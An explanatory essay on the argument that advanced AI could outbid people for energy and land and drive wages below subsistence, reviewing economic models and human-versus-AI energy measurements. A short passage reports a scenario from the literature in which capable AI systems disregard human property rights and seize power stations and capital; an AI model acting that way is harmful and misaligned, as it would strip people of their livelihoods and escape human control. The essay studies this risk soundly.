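# Would advanced AI outcompete humans for energy? The argument that people could lose their means of subsistence, and the evidence

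## The claim and its six premises

Some economists and AI researchers argue that AI could one day compete with people for energy, and that people could lose. People need energy to live, mostly as food, and AI systems need electricity to run. In the simplest version of the argument, if a machine produces more value from a unit of energy than a person does, its owner can pay more for that unit, and in an open market the energy goes to the machine. With enough such machines, people may no longer be able to afford what they need to live. This could happen through prices alone, even if AI systems had no goals involving people.

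The idea is older than the current wave of AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quoted a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which competing robot industries drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond what humans can afford. Around the same time, the economist Robin Hanson built a growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* in which wages can fall below what a human needs if machines can run on less. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), described humans and AI entities competing for land and energy. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith mostly argued that people would keep well-paid jobs, but he named energy as the resource that could prevent this, and he moved that warning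 to the top when he reposted the essay in 2026. In January 2025, Barnett (2025) set out the wage argument for the research organisation Epoch AI in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. A month later, Grant Slatton wrote on X that biology imposes a minimum wage of about 100 watts on people, and asked what happens when a better worker runs on 10.

### Watts, food and electricity

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a kilowatt-hour is the energy used in one hour at a rate of 1,000 watts. Slatton's 100 watts is roughly the rate at which a human body burns food, averaged over day and night. At that rate, a person needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 2,000 food calories.

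In an example with invented numbers, a labourer earns $24 a day and spends all of it on those 2.4 kilowatt-hours, so she can pay at most $10 for each. A machine uses one kilowatt-hour to produce services worth $15 after the costs of chips and upkeep, so its owner gains from buying energy at any price below $15. If both want the last available kilowatt-hour, the owner can outbid her.

In practice, electricity sells for a small fraction of either sum, because generators can usually supply more of it for about what it costs to make. The most that any buyer would pay starts to matter only when supply can no longer grow. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about whether that will ever happen.

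The labourer and the machine's owner also differ in what they need, which is mainly food for one and electricity for the other. But food and electricity production can compete for land and fuel. A field can carry crops or solar panels, and natural gas can go to a power station or a fertiliser plant. Households need electricity too, for uses such as heat and refrigeration. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a scenario based on competition for land, in which farming becomes less profitable than covering farmland with solar panels for machines, food supplies shrink, and most people starve. It is a story without an estimate, but it shows why land matters in an argument about energy. To compare a meal with a computation fairly, one has to trace both back to primary energy, meaning all the energy that people take from nature, before power stations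 and engines lose part of it as heat.

### What sets a wage

The subsistence level is the income, or the bundle of goods, that a person needs to stay alive. A wage can fall below it because pay drops or because food and shelter become more expensive. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that these prices can rise even when pay doesn't fall. Workers whose pay buys as many manufactured goods as before can still end up worse off if richer bidders push up the price of the land under their homes.

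In a competitive market, the wage tends toward the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of work. Suppose ten workers on a farm harvest 100 sacks of grain and an eleventh brings the total to 104. The farmer will pay the eleventh no more than four sacks. If the workers are interchangeable, he need not pay the others more either, since losing any one of them would reduce the harvest by the same four sacks. The eleventh adds so little because the farm's land is a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot increase. Machines that can do the farm work count as additional workers, so they lower the marginal product further unless better methods or more equipment raise it again.

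Trammell and Korinek find that wages may rise or fall under full automation, depending on how output responds when all inputs grow together, how important natural resources are, and the direction of technical change.

Much of the optimistic case relies on two more terms. The opportunity cost of doing something is the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make at a lower opportunity cost than others can, even if it is worse at making it in absolute terms. Suppose an AI system can produce 10 translations or 20 designs in an hour, and a person can produce 2 translations or 1 design. The AI system gives up two designs for each translation it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. So the person has a comparative advantage in translating, even though she is five times slower at it, and total output is highest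 when she translates and the AI system designs.

Her pay, however, is limited by the price of machine time. Her two translations can't sell for more than the machine's cost of producing two, which is a fifth of the price of a machine-hour. She does fine if machine-hours are expensive, but if they cost 50 cents, her hour is worth at most ten cents.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects comparative advantage to keep humans relevant in the short term. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and so cheap that the argument stops applying. Strictly speaking, everyone always has a comparative advantage, but it may no longer earn them a living wage.

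### The six premises

Laid out in full, the argument that people could lose their means of subsistence to AI needs all of the following:

1. AI can do all the work that people do, physical work included.
2. It does that work with less energy than people need, or at lower cost.
3. Machines can multiply until a resource that humans also depend on becomes the limit.
4. That resource is energy, or the land that captures it, and its supply does not keep up.
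5. The owners of the AI systems, or the systems themselves, outbid people for it.
6. People have no other income, and no right, that secures them a share.

The first premise concerns what Barnett calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. If the premise is false and AI can't do some essential jobs, workers will move into those jobs, which will pay well because the rest of the economy depends on them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model this case with a simple production function in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, the share of income that goes to human work settles at a positive level as long as some essential tasks require a human, however good AI becomes at everything else, but tends toward zero once AI can do all of them. Hanson reaches a similar result by considering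 what customers want. If people will pay for service from a human, perhaps for the status of it, wages can keep rising with the economy even after machines have taken most jobs.

The premise about energy and cost joins the two with "or", but the full argument needs machines to use less energy than people for the same work as well as cost less. Lower cost at current prices is enough to displace workers, and a machine can achieve that while using more energy than a person if energy is cheap. The cost of a job is *c* + *e* × *p*, where *p* is the price of energy, *e* is the energy the job takes (for a person, the energy needed to live while doing it) and *c* is everything else. When *p* is low, which worker is cheaper depends mainly on *c*, but in the future the argument describes, *p* is very high and it depends mainly on *e*. A machine that costs less today but uses more energy would therefore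 lose its advantage as energy grew scarce, and people would become the cheaper workers again before the price rose high enough to starve them.

Smith disputes the multiplication step. The argument works only if it is easy to turn more energy into more AI, but AI also needs compute, the processing capacity of chips and the data centres that house them. Humans don't need compute to think. If chips stay hard to make, the owners of AI will run out of chips before they run out of energy, and will have no reason to bid for power they can't use.

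Suppose it is easy, but new power plants can keep pace at a steady cost. Then AI could use a hundred times as much electricity as the whole world does now without pricing anybody out of it. Wages might still collapse because of some other bottleneck, leaving people short of money even though energy stayed cheap. Barnett suggests that the bottleneck could be factories, roads and other ordinary capital in the short term, and land and energy in the long run.

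The bidding premise is mostly straightforward, but it depends on who would pay for what the machines produce. In the toy example, the machine's kilowatt-hour was worth $15 because somebody would pay $15 for the result. If most people have lost their wages, the buyer must be a person who still has wealth, a firm building more machines, or an AI system spending on its own account. These buyers must also want enough of the machines' output to keep bidding after food and fuel have become expensive for everyone else. A small number of very rich people who were satisfied with what they had would leave a good deal of energy unclaimed, though they might not be satisfied, since rockets and data centres can use very large amounts. Rules can also make the premise fail, by capping what data centres may draw from the grid or by reserving power for households, because the highest bid then no longer decides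 who gets the energy.

The remaining premise concerns what people own besides their labor. A family that lives on dividends, a pension or rent can eat without earning wages. People who own a scarce resource can even gain from the scarcity. In Korinek and Stiglitz's account, when a fixed factor limits growth, its owners collect the gains that workers lose. A farmer with a thousand acres, for example, benefits from a land shortage, at least until she sells. If people hold enough property, or if governments tax the new wealth and redistribute it, nobody need go hungry even if the other five premises are true.

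### Three outcomes that get run together

The weakest of the three claims is that wages fall below subsistence. It requires AI that can replace workers for less than it costs to keep a person alive, and some bottleneck, not necessarily energy, that holds down the value of labour. This differs from the claim that human labour's share of income vanishes. In the simplest case that Korinek and Stiglitz describe, where capital expands as freely as machine labour, the human share goes to zero while the wage stays the same.

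Barnett's argument goes no further than this. He says he is analysing wages, not welfare, and his overall outlook is "broadly optimistic" because people might live on investments, government support or charity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, repeats his odds without that context. It reports that "economic models suggest" a chance of roughly 33% that wages crash below subsistence within 20 years, and 67% within a century. Those numbers are Barnett's personal guesses, which he presents as guesses, and did not come from a model.

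The economist Bryan Caplan, restating Hanson's position in *What the Future Holds* after a conversation with him, writes that wages for humans and robots alike fall to subsistence, but humans consume far more than that because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. This describes humans on average. In the formal model, too, human income rises if humans keep a constant fraction of the capital, but the model doesn't include how that capital is divided among them. Someone who owns nothing but her labour would earn only a subsistence wage.

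The next claim is that people lose their income from every source. Wages, dividends, rents, pensions and public support all have to fail, or the price of necessities has to rise faster than all of them. The argument needs all six premises to hold. Growiec and colleagues describe an intermediate case, a dual economy in which AI systems control their own earnings and accumulate capital alongside humans, while respecting human property. The human share of the world's capital then shrinks toward zero. But a small share of an enormous economy can still provide a comfortable living, and people who keep their fields and power plants don't starve just because others build many more. They get into trouble if they sell what they own, or if they have to buy their food and energy at prices the AI economy sets.

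AI could also seize resources by force. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a separate scenario, in which two economies on one planet come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights and takes all the physical capital. Human incomes are then whatever the AI systems choose to leave, possibly zero, and taxes and transfers no longer matter. Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote that their proposed remedies work only if superintelligent AI doesn't use its powers to cancel the property rights those remedies depend on.

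Most of the economics above no longer applies at that point. An AI system that used ten times as much energy as a person to do the same work would be outbid whenever energy was expensive, but it could still seize the power station.

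## How much energy people and AI systems use for the same work

As long as AI systems have to buy their energy, energy scarcity gives an advantage to the worker, human or machine, that uses less energy for the same job.

Whether a person or an AI system uses less energy for the same work depends heavily on what one counts for the person. A human brain uses about 20 watts and a human body about 100. An average American uses about 10,000 watts if one includes her car, her house and the factories that supply her. Published comparisons range from AI emitting 4,400 times less carbon than a person to write a page of text to AI-assisted programming emitting 33 times more than programming by hand. Much of that gap comes from what the researchers chose to count.

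### What to count for a person

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, who researches what an economy run by AI might look like, uses figures of 20 watts for the brain and 100 for the whole body. The 20 is a round number, and some estimates for smaller people are closer to 13. A worker needs at least the 100 watts, because the rest of the body needs energy too, even though the brain's figure is the natural one to compare with a chip's.

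The broadest measure of energy use per person is all the primary energy people use, divided by the population. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, or about 2,500 watts for each of 8 billion people. For the United States, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) cites 88,200 kilowatt-hours per person in 2022, a continuous average of about 10,000 watts. Other estimates are closer to 9,000 watts, partly because statisticians disagree about how much primary energy to count for each kilowatt-hour of wind, solar or hydropower.

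A full-time job takes about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, but the body burns food in all 8,760. At 100 watts, it uses 876 kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.44 kilowatt-hours for each hour worked, which is equivalent to drawing 440 watts only during working hours. On the same basis, the 10,000 watts of primary energy used per American becomes 44 kilowatts (39 if one starts from 9,000 watts). Including childhood and retirement, with say 40 working years in a life of 80, doubles these figures. Shulman points out that an AI system can work all 8,760 hours and needs no years of school or retirement.

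People disagree about whether to count all of a person's energy consumption. Ren and colleagues argue for counting it because an employer in effect rents part of somebody's life, and the salary covers the commute and the home as well as the calories burnt in typing. But people consume energy whether or not they work. Replacing a translator with software would save her 10,000 watts only if she stopped consuming. If she goes on eating, heating her flat and driving, total energy use rises by whatever the software needs.

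The argument about subsistence does consider something like that. It concerns who can still afford energy once it has become very expensive, so the best figure to use for a person is the least she can live on. That's more than 100 watts, because growing, processing, transporting and cooking food also takes energy, in rich countries usually several times what the food contains, and most people need some heating in winter. But it's far below 10,000 watts, because people would give up things like tumble dryers long before they gave up food. Ren and colleagues give home electricity use as 4,437 kilowatt-hours a year for an American and 349 for an Indian, or about 500 watts against 40.

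### What machines use

Nvidia's H200, a chip that many data centres use for AI, draws up to 700 watts. Ren and colleagues assume that 40% of a server's energy goes to parts other than the AI chips, and that cooling and other overheads add 17% to the server's total. On those assumptions, a chip drawing 700 watts accounts for about 1,400 watts in total, as much as 14 human bodies. The 40% looks about right. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports measurements on a system with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which drew 1,406 watts on average while a coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests code over many steps) worked on it. Readings from the AI chips alone missed about 44% of the energy.

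One chip can serve many users at once, so its wattage alone doesn't show how much energy a single answer uses, but developers have published some figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that a ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, according to Fortune (2026). Two months later, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and data-centre overhead. The AI chips accounted for 58% of that, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI's power drain* (2025).

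A human body uses 0.34 watt-hours in 12 seconds, and few people can write a useful answer to anything in that time. AI systems therefore probably use less energy than people to answer short questions, even if one counts only what the body uses during the minute or two spent on the answer. However, these figures come from the companies themselves and are more than a year old. Google's figure also excludes requests for images and video, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025).

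Longer tasks take far more energy. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses another source's estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for one GPT-5 prompt with a long input and a lot of reasoning, about a hundred times Altman's average. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates, gives 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, about 14 times that for an answer from a reasoning model, and 150 watt-hours for a task delegated to a coding agent, or 440 times as much as the short answer. The agent uses more energy because it calls its model repeatedly, and each call processes a growing record of the job.

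That 150 could be anywhere from 60 to 290, because it comes from the logs of just two people and depends on how much energy a model needs to re-read text it has already processed, which no provider discloses. One of the two people tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed for new text. The same logs suggest that a developer's full day of using such agents takes about 2,150 watt-hours, nearly as much as the 2,400 the developer's body uses in 24 hours. The developer is still working, so the agents' energy use is added to the body's.

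Direct measurements on smaller setups give somewhat lower numbers. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents that ran engineering simulations on a single local machine used a median of 17 to 98 watt-hours per run, depending on the type of task, and almost all of the difference came from how long the run took. In *AgentStop* (2026), a small model running locally used about 3 watt-hours on each coding task that it failed. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) argues that failed runs should be counted because they use energy without finishing the job. An agent that succeeds half the time uses, on average, two runs' worth of energy for each finished job.

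Training a model also uses energy. The developer spends that energy once, so the share per query depends on how many queries the model answers. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, used figures of 1,287 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3, one full retraining a month and 10 million queries a day. That comes to 4.3 watt-hours per query, more than ten times the figure Altman later gave for answering a query. At a billion queries a day, it would be 0.04 watt-hours. Newer models take much more energy to train, but they also have far more users.

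People need training too, as Altman remarked in New Delhi in February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the comparison. A person who uses 100 watts for 20 years needs about 17,500 kilowatt-hours of food energy, or 0.22 kilowatt-hours for each hour of a 40-year career. That isn't negligible, and it trains only one worker, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as there are chips for. Altman also said that a trained AI had "probably" caught up with people in energy efficiency per query. The 12-second comparison supports this for short questions.

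### The same task done by both

A decade ago, machines appeared far less energy-efficient than people. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, compared a Go player's brain, which uses 20 watts, with the 2016 version of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. AlphaGo ran on about 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, which Wu estimated used 164,000 watts, about 8,000 times as much as the brain. The estimate relied on assumed wattages per chip, and the comparison left out the rest of the player's body, but the gap was so wide that neither mattered much. The comparison is now only of historical interest.

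Tomlinson and colleagues made the best-known comparison for modern systems, but they measured carbon emissions, not energy. For the human writer, they used the average American's annual emissions of 15 tonnes and a writing speed of 300 words an hour, which a writers' magazine had attributed to Mark Twain. At that speed, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes and causes about 1,400 grams of emissions, compared with 180 grams for an Indian writer. For ChatGPT, they added an informal online estimate of the emissions from answering a query to a share of the emissions from training, and got 2.2 grams.

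They estimate that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page than a person does. Dividing 1,400 by 2.2 gives about 640, but they report 1,100 for ChatGPT, so they seem to have assumed that a query produces more than one page. For illustrations, they assumed that an artist spends 3.2 hours on each image and estimated that AI emits 310 to 2,900 times less.

These ratios assume that the machine's page is good enough for its purpose, and they leave out revision. They also count emissions from the writer's whole life, including her car, but almost none of the user's. By the paper's figures, an American who spends a minute typing a prompt and waiting for the reply accounts for 30 grams, about 15 times as much as the AI. Even so, the writer's laptop alone, at 75 watts, would emit 27 grams while she wrote the page, about 12 times ChatGPT's figure.

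Ren and colleagues, a team that partly overlaps with the previous one, made the same comparison for energy. They estimated that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, needed 0.020 kilowatt-hours to write a 500-word page. A person writing 300 words an hour takes 1.67 hours, and an American's share of home electricity over that time is 0.85 kilowatt-hours, or 44 times as much. The ratio rises to about 860 if all American primary energy is counted, and falls to 3.4 if Indian home electricity is used instead. The American writer used 3,500 times as much energy as Gemma-2B-it, a much smaller model from Google, and emitted 4,400 times as much carbon. These figures exclude the training of both the models and the people.

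By the measures that matter for subsistence, the writer's body uses 0.17 kilowatt-hours in 1.67 hours, about eight times the model's figure, or 0.73 if each working hour includes a share of the energy her body uses during the rest of the week. Her brain alone uses 0.033 kilowatt-hours, so a 2024 model used less energy than even her brain to write a page of routine text, provided its first draft was good enough. Ren and colleagues warn that bigger models could reverse the result, especially when compared with people who consume as little as the average Indian.

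*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that programming with GPT-4's help had about 33 times the carbon footprint of programming by hand. But it counted only a 4-watt laptop for programming by hand. For GPT-4, it estimated 0.011 kilowatt-hours per query, including 0.0088 for training. Counting the programmer's body as well, at 100 watts, would multiply the human figure by 26 and remove most of the difference. Spreading the training energy over more queries would reduce the difference further.

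### A test on professional work

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) metered the energy of a machine doing a professional's job from beginning to end, which none of those studies did. The researchers took 220 tasks from 44 occupations, each with a human expert's finished work and a record of how long it took. They gave the same tasks to five open models, which they could run on hardware they could meter. Another AI model compared each result with the expert's without being told which was which. The study counted a win or a tie as a success and a loss as worthless, but it included the energy used in either case.

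The most productive of the five, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, used 0.430 megajoules a task on average, or about 119 watt-hours, and saved 1.64 hours of expert time. This works out at 73 watt-hours for each human hour saved, with the failures included. How good that is depends, again, on the human side:

| What one counts for an hour of a person's work | Watt-hours | Multiple of GLM 5.2's 73 |
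|---|---|---|
| Brain, during that hour | 20 | 0.3 |
| Body, during that hour | 100 | 1.4 |
| Body, all year, spread over working hours | 440 | 6 |
| Body, whole life, spread over working hours | 880 | 12 |
| All primary energy, world average | 11,000 | 150 |
| All primary energy, United States | 44,000 | 600 |

The row with 440 comes closest to the comparison in the subsistence argument, and in it the machine uses about a sixth as much energy as the worker. The 73 covers the electricity used by chips, processors and memory but not cooling, and a gas-fired power station burns about twice as much energy in fuel as it produces in electricity. Adding 17% for cooling and doubling the result to count fuel raises 73 to about 170. A full count would also raise the 440, probably by more, because it covers only the food the worker eats and not the energy used to farm, transport and cook it.

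A more serious correction is needed when the experts also use AI. In Zeinali and colleagues' comparison with such experts, the time GLM 5.2 saved per unit of energy fell by 65%, because the experts were faster and their work was harder to match. GLM 5.2 then needs about 210 watt-hours of electricity for each hour saved, or nearly 500 watt-hours of fuel after the same corrections, which is slightly more than the energy in the worker's food.

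The success rates are also uncertain. The AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 GLM results that both examined, and the study didn't count the time people would need to find out which results are usable. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, saved about two-thirds as much time as GLM 5.2 with less than a quarter of the energy. It used about 26 watt-hours for each hour saved.

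These comparisons all concern desk work, but the premise also covers physical work. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy in food into motion, while a good electric motor converts about nine-tenths of its electricity, so machines have long been more energy-efficient at plain lifting and hauling. A robot that has to find its way around a kitchen also needs energy for computing. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, expects people to keep jobs longest where the work demands neither great strength nor much thought, and where energy use could determine whether a human or a machine does it. He notes that human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need increasingly scarce minerals that take a lot of energy to recover.

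### What the electricity costs

At today's electricity prices, a machine could use far more energy than a human brain and still be cheap to run. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a machine that matches a person's abilities but uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below the $14.25 minimum wage in Massachusetts, where he lived. Byrnes originally wrote 10,000 times, but changed the figure after a reader calculated that the electricity would then cost about $18 an hour even at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

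The $2 covers only electricity, which is usually a small part of the cost of computing. GLM 5.2's tasks cost $1.92 each in rented machine time, of which electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would account for about one cent. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents still cost much less than people. People charged an average of $24.79 for tasks that agents attempted for $0.94 to $2.39 and in 88% less time, though the agents' work wasn't always good enough to use.

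Byrnes's machine would be no threat in a world short of energy. It needs 20 kilowatt-hours for an hour's work, while a person needs 0.44 kilowatt-hours of food. If both had to pay $10 per kilowatt-hour, the most the labourer in the earlier example could afford, the machine's energy would cost $200 an hour and the person's $4.40. GLM 5.2, at 73 watt-hours, would cost 73 cents. If food and electricity cost the same per kilowatt-hour, a machine that does one person's work would break even with that person at 440 watts, or 22 times the power of a brain. Counting the energy used to produce food would raise the break-even point.

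Operators could also cut their energy use by running models more slowly if electricity became expensive. When Zeinali and colleagues ran one model on eight chips instead of one, it finished only 22% sooner and used 3.2 times the energy, for results of nearly the same value. An operator paying 10 cents per kilowatt-hour may well choose eight chips, but at $10 would probably go back to one and wait. People can't make a similar saving, since working more slowly wouldn't let them live on a third of their food.

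The same data show how much buyers could pay for energy. GLM 5.2 produced $168 of value per megajoule after subtracting the cost of running it, or about $600 per kilowatt-hour. But Zeinali and colleagues valued the work at the wages of the people who do it now. If machines did most such work, its price would fall, and buyers would bid less for energy.

### Better chips, physical limits and the brain

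From the 1940s until about 2000, the number of computations a computer could do per joule (one watt for one second) doubled about every year and a half, a trend known as Koomey's law. Since then, each doubling has taken closer to two and a half years. Software can improve faster than that. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* reports that the energy used for a median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in 12 months. The median can also fall because people send more easy prompts, and this one leaves out the long agent tasks that use the most energy.

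People also ask for more answers when answers get cheaper. *Energy per Successful Goal* cites the ride-hailing company Uber, whose price per token (a word or part of a word) halved in a year while its token use grew by 450%. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price would nearly triple the bill.

Physics allows computers to become much more energy-efficient. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature that's about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, the chip before the H200, does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, so each takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum. But one multiplication erases hundreds or thousands of bits, so the chip really uses between a few hundred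 thousand and a few million times the minimum. Reaching the minimum would take about 20 doublings of energy efficiency, or 50 years at the recent pace. Progress may well stop before then, because circuits that run close to the limit make too many errors.

Shulman uses a more modest benchmark, the human brain. It runs on 20 watts, so a device that efficient is possible. How far today's chips are from that efficiency depends on how much computation a brain does, which nobody knows. Shulman says an H100 "maybe" matches a brain. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, but the methods he compared mostly gave answers from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and a few went far higher. Some count the connections between neurons and how often they fire, and others scale up from a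 well-understood part such as the retina. All of them assume software that uses each operation as well as the brain does.

An H100 chip uses about 1,400 watts, including cooling and the rest of the server. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, one H100 matches one person, and its power use is about three times the break-even point of 440 watts. At the recent pace of improvement, chips would reach break-even in around four years. If a brain does 10¹³ operations a second, one chip could do the work of a hundred people at 14 watts each, which is already below break-even. At 10¹⁷, replacing one person would take a hundred chips and 140 kilowatts, and chips would need more than 20 years to reach break-even. GLM 5.2's results don't depend on these estimates, because Zeinali and colleagues measured the energy used for the work directly. The energy needed for jobs that no machine can do yet can't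 be measured, and the estimates range from well below 440 watts to well above it.

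## How cheap machine labour could push wages below the cost of living

### The 100-watt floor

Slatton wrote that people have a biological minimum wage of about 100 watts. The economist Ben Golub objected on X that this is a cost, not a minimum wage. He's right about the term, because a minimum wage is a law that forbids employers to pay less, even to someone who would accept it, whereas food is something a worker has to buy. But a commenter on *What about the horses*, a post defending human wages on the forum LessWrong, replied that the effect is the same, because anyone who accepted less than the equivalent of 100 watts would starve. In either case, a person whose work is worth less than the minimum won't have a job.

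When jobs disappear, a government can lower the legal minimum wage but not the biological floor. Wages can still fall below the biological floor, because someone with savings, or with a family that feeds her, can take a job that pays less than her food costs.

Korinek and Stiglitz consider subsistence wages from the employer's side, using a model that Stiglitz built in 1976 for developing countries. In the model, workers' productivity depends on how well their wages feed them. Suppose a well-fed labourer digs ditches worth $8 a day, but the food that keeps her fit costs $10. An employer who pays her $10 loses $2 a day, and paying her $8 leaves her so hungry that she soon digs only $6 worth, so nobody hires her. If the state gives her the food, she can take the job for $8, or even for $1. Jobs that pay less than subsistence would therefore exist mainly where people have other support. Elsewhere,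 a fall in the value of work to below subsistence would cause unemployment.

Markets already set some wages this low. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an earlier post by the same author, points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and that a billion people there can't afford a healthy diet, though war and drought, not just low wages, cause some of this. The commenter also mentions people in rich countries whom employers would pay well below the legal minimum because of their cognitive disabilities.

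### Barnett's model

Barnett gives a reason why most people's work could lose that much of its value. He begins with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a textbook formula for how much an economy produces:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

*Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *A* is the level of technology, and *W* is a fixed factor such as land or energy. In a competitive market, each factor's exponent is also its share of income, so if *c* is 0.1, the owners of the fixed factor collect 10% of total income. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling *L*, *K* and *W* together would double output, but the supply of *W* is fixed.

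In this formula the marginal product of labour, and so the wage, is *a* × *Y* / *L*. Barnett counts AGI as additional labour, and each addition lowers the wage much as the eleventh farmhand did. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same result for AI that substitutes perfectly for people, and notes that the AI's own rental price falls with the wage. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when one more machine worker lowers the wage, all the pay that existing workers, human and machine, lose goes to the owners of capital, which has become scarcer relative to labour.

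How far the wage falls depends on what else grows. If *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, multiplying labour by 1,000 while nothing else changes cuts the wage by 94%. Barnett thinks something like this could happen for a while, because people can add chips faster than most other capital. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) bases its model on the same difference in speed. But Barnett calls this simple version of his argument "imprecise and potentially misleading", because AGI would also help to build factories and invent things.

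If capital also grows 1,000-fold, only *W* stays fixed, and the wage is multiplied by 1,000⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 0.1, the wage halves. If *c* is 0.3, with *a* and *b* correspondingly smaller, it falls by about 87%. To keep the wage unchanged, technology would have to double in the first case and improve eightfold in the second. If technology improved by 1% a year, that would take about 70 years or 210 years.

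Halving wages wouldn't cause starvation, at least in a rich country. If someone earns 30 times what it costs to stay alive, their wage would fall to that cost only after labour and capital had grown about 84,000-fold if *c* is 0.3, or 600 trillion-fold if *c* is 0.1. The poorest workers would reach that point long before anyone else. For someone who earns three times the cost of staying alive, it would take 39-fold growth if *c* is 0.3, or 59,000-fold if *c* is 0.1.

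### How easily other inputs replace land and energy

The figure of 600 trillion workers is absurd. Even at 10 watts each, they would need about 5% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and in the formula they share a fixed supply of energy. The figure can get this high because, in the formula, more labour and capital can make up for any shortage of land or energy.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In a Cobb-Douglas function it is always 1, so the owners of the fixed resource collect the same share of income however scarce the resource becomes. As the resource becomes scarcer, their share grows if the elasticity is below 1 and shrinks toward zero if it is above 1. The table uses a more general formula in which the elasticity can differ from 1. It assumes that labour and capital grow 1,000-fold while the resource and technology stay the same.

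| Elasticity of substitution | Wage left if the resource earns 10% of income at the start | Wage left if it earns 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 71% |
| 1 (Barnett's formula) | 50% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The elasticity affects the wage more than the starting share does. With an elasticity of 2, the wage barely falls, and further economic growth would hardly lower it more. With an elasticity of 0.5, the wage falls almost to zero.

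Researchers have measured this number for some industries. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025) cites estimates above 1 for real estate, where builders can put more floors on the same plot. Those estimates are weak evidence about food or electricity, because nobody can replace most of the sunlight in a wheat field, or most of the power in a data centre, by hiring more staff. But people have a strong incentive to invent ways to use less of whatever is scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that if land became the limit and its elasticity was below 1, all technical progress would eventually go into using land more productively, and the economy would grow only as fast as those improvements allowed.

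Better technology raises the wage in Barnett's formula, but it doesn't let workers rent more land. The rent of land is *c* × *Y* / *W*, so dividing the wage by the rent cancels out both output and technology. If labour grows 1,000-fold, a worker can rent only a thousandth as much land with an hour's pay as before, whatever *A* and *c* are.

An acre of American cropland rents for roughly $150 a year and can grow enough maize to give about 20 people 2,000 calories a day. Someone who earns $30 an hour can rent it for five hours' work. After the thousandfold expansion, she would need 5,000 hours for the acre, or a manageable 250 hours for the twentieth of it that feeds her. Someone who now earns $1.50 an hour would need 5,000 hours a year for that twentieth, more than twice a full-time job, before paying for seed or fuel. With an elasticity of 2, rents would rise only about 32-fold relative to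 wages, and both could afford enough land to feed themselves.

### Technology and Barnett's forecasts

For most of history, growing populations used up the gains from better farming, and wages stayed close to subsistence. After the Industrial Revolution, invention outpaced population growth and wages rose. Barnett thinks AGI could speed up invention enough to keep wages rising for many years.

He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, every additional AGI lowers the wage and nothing raises it again.

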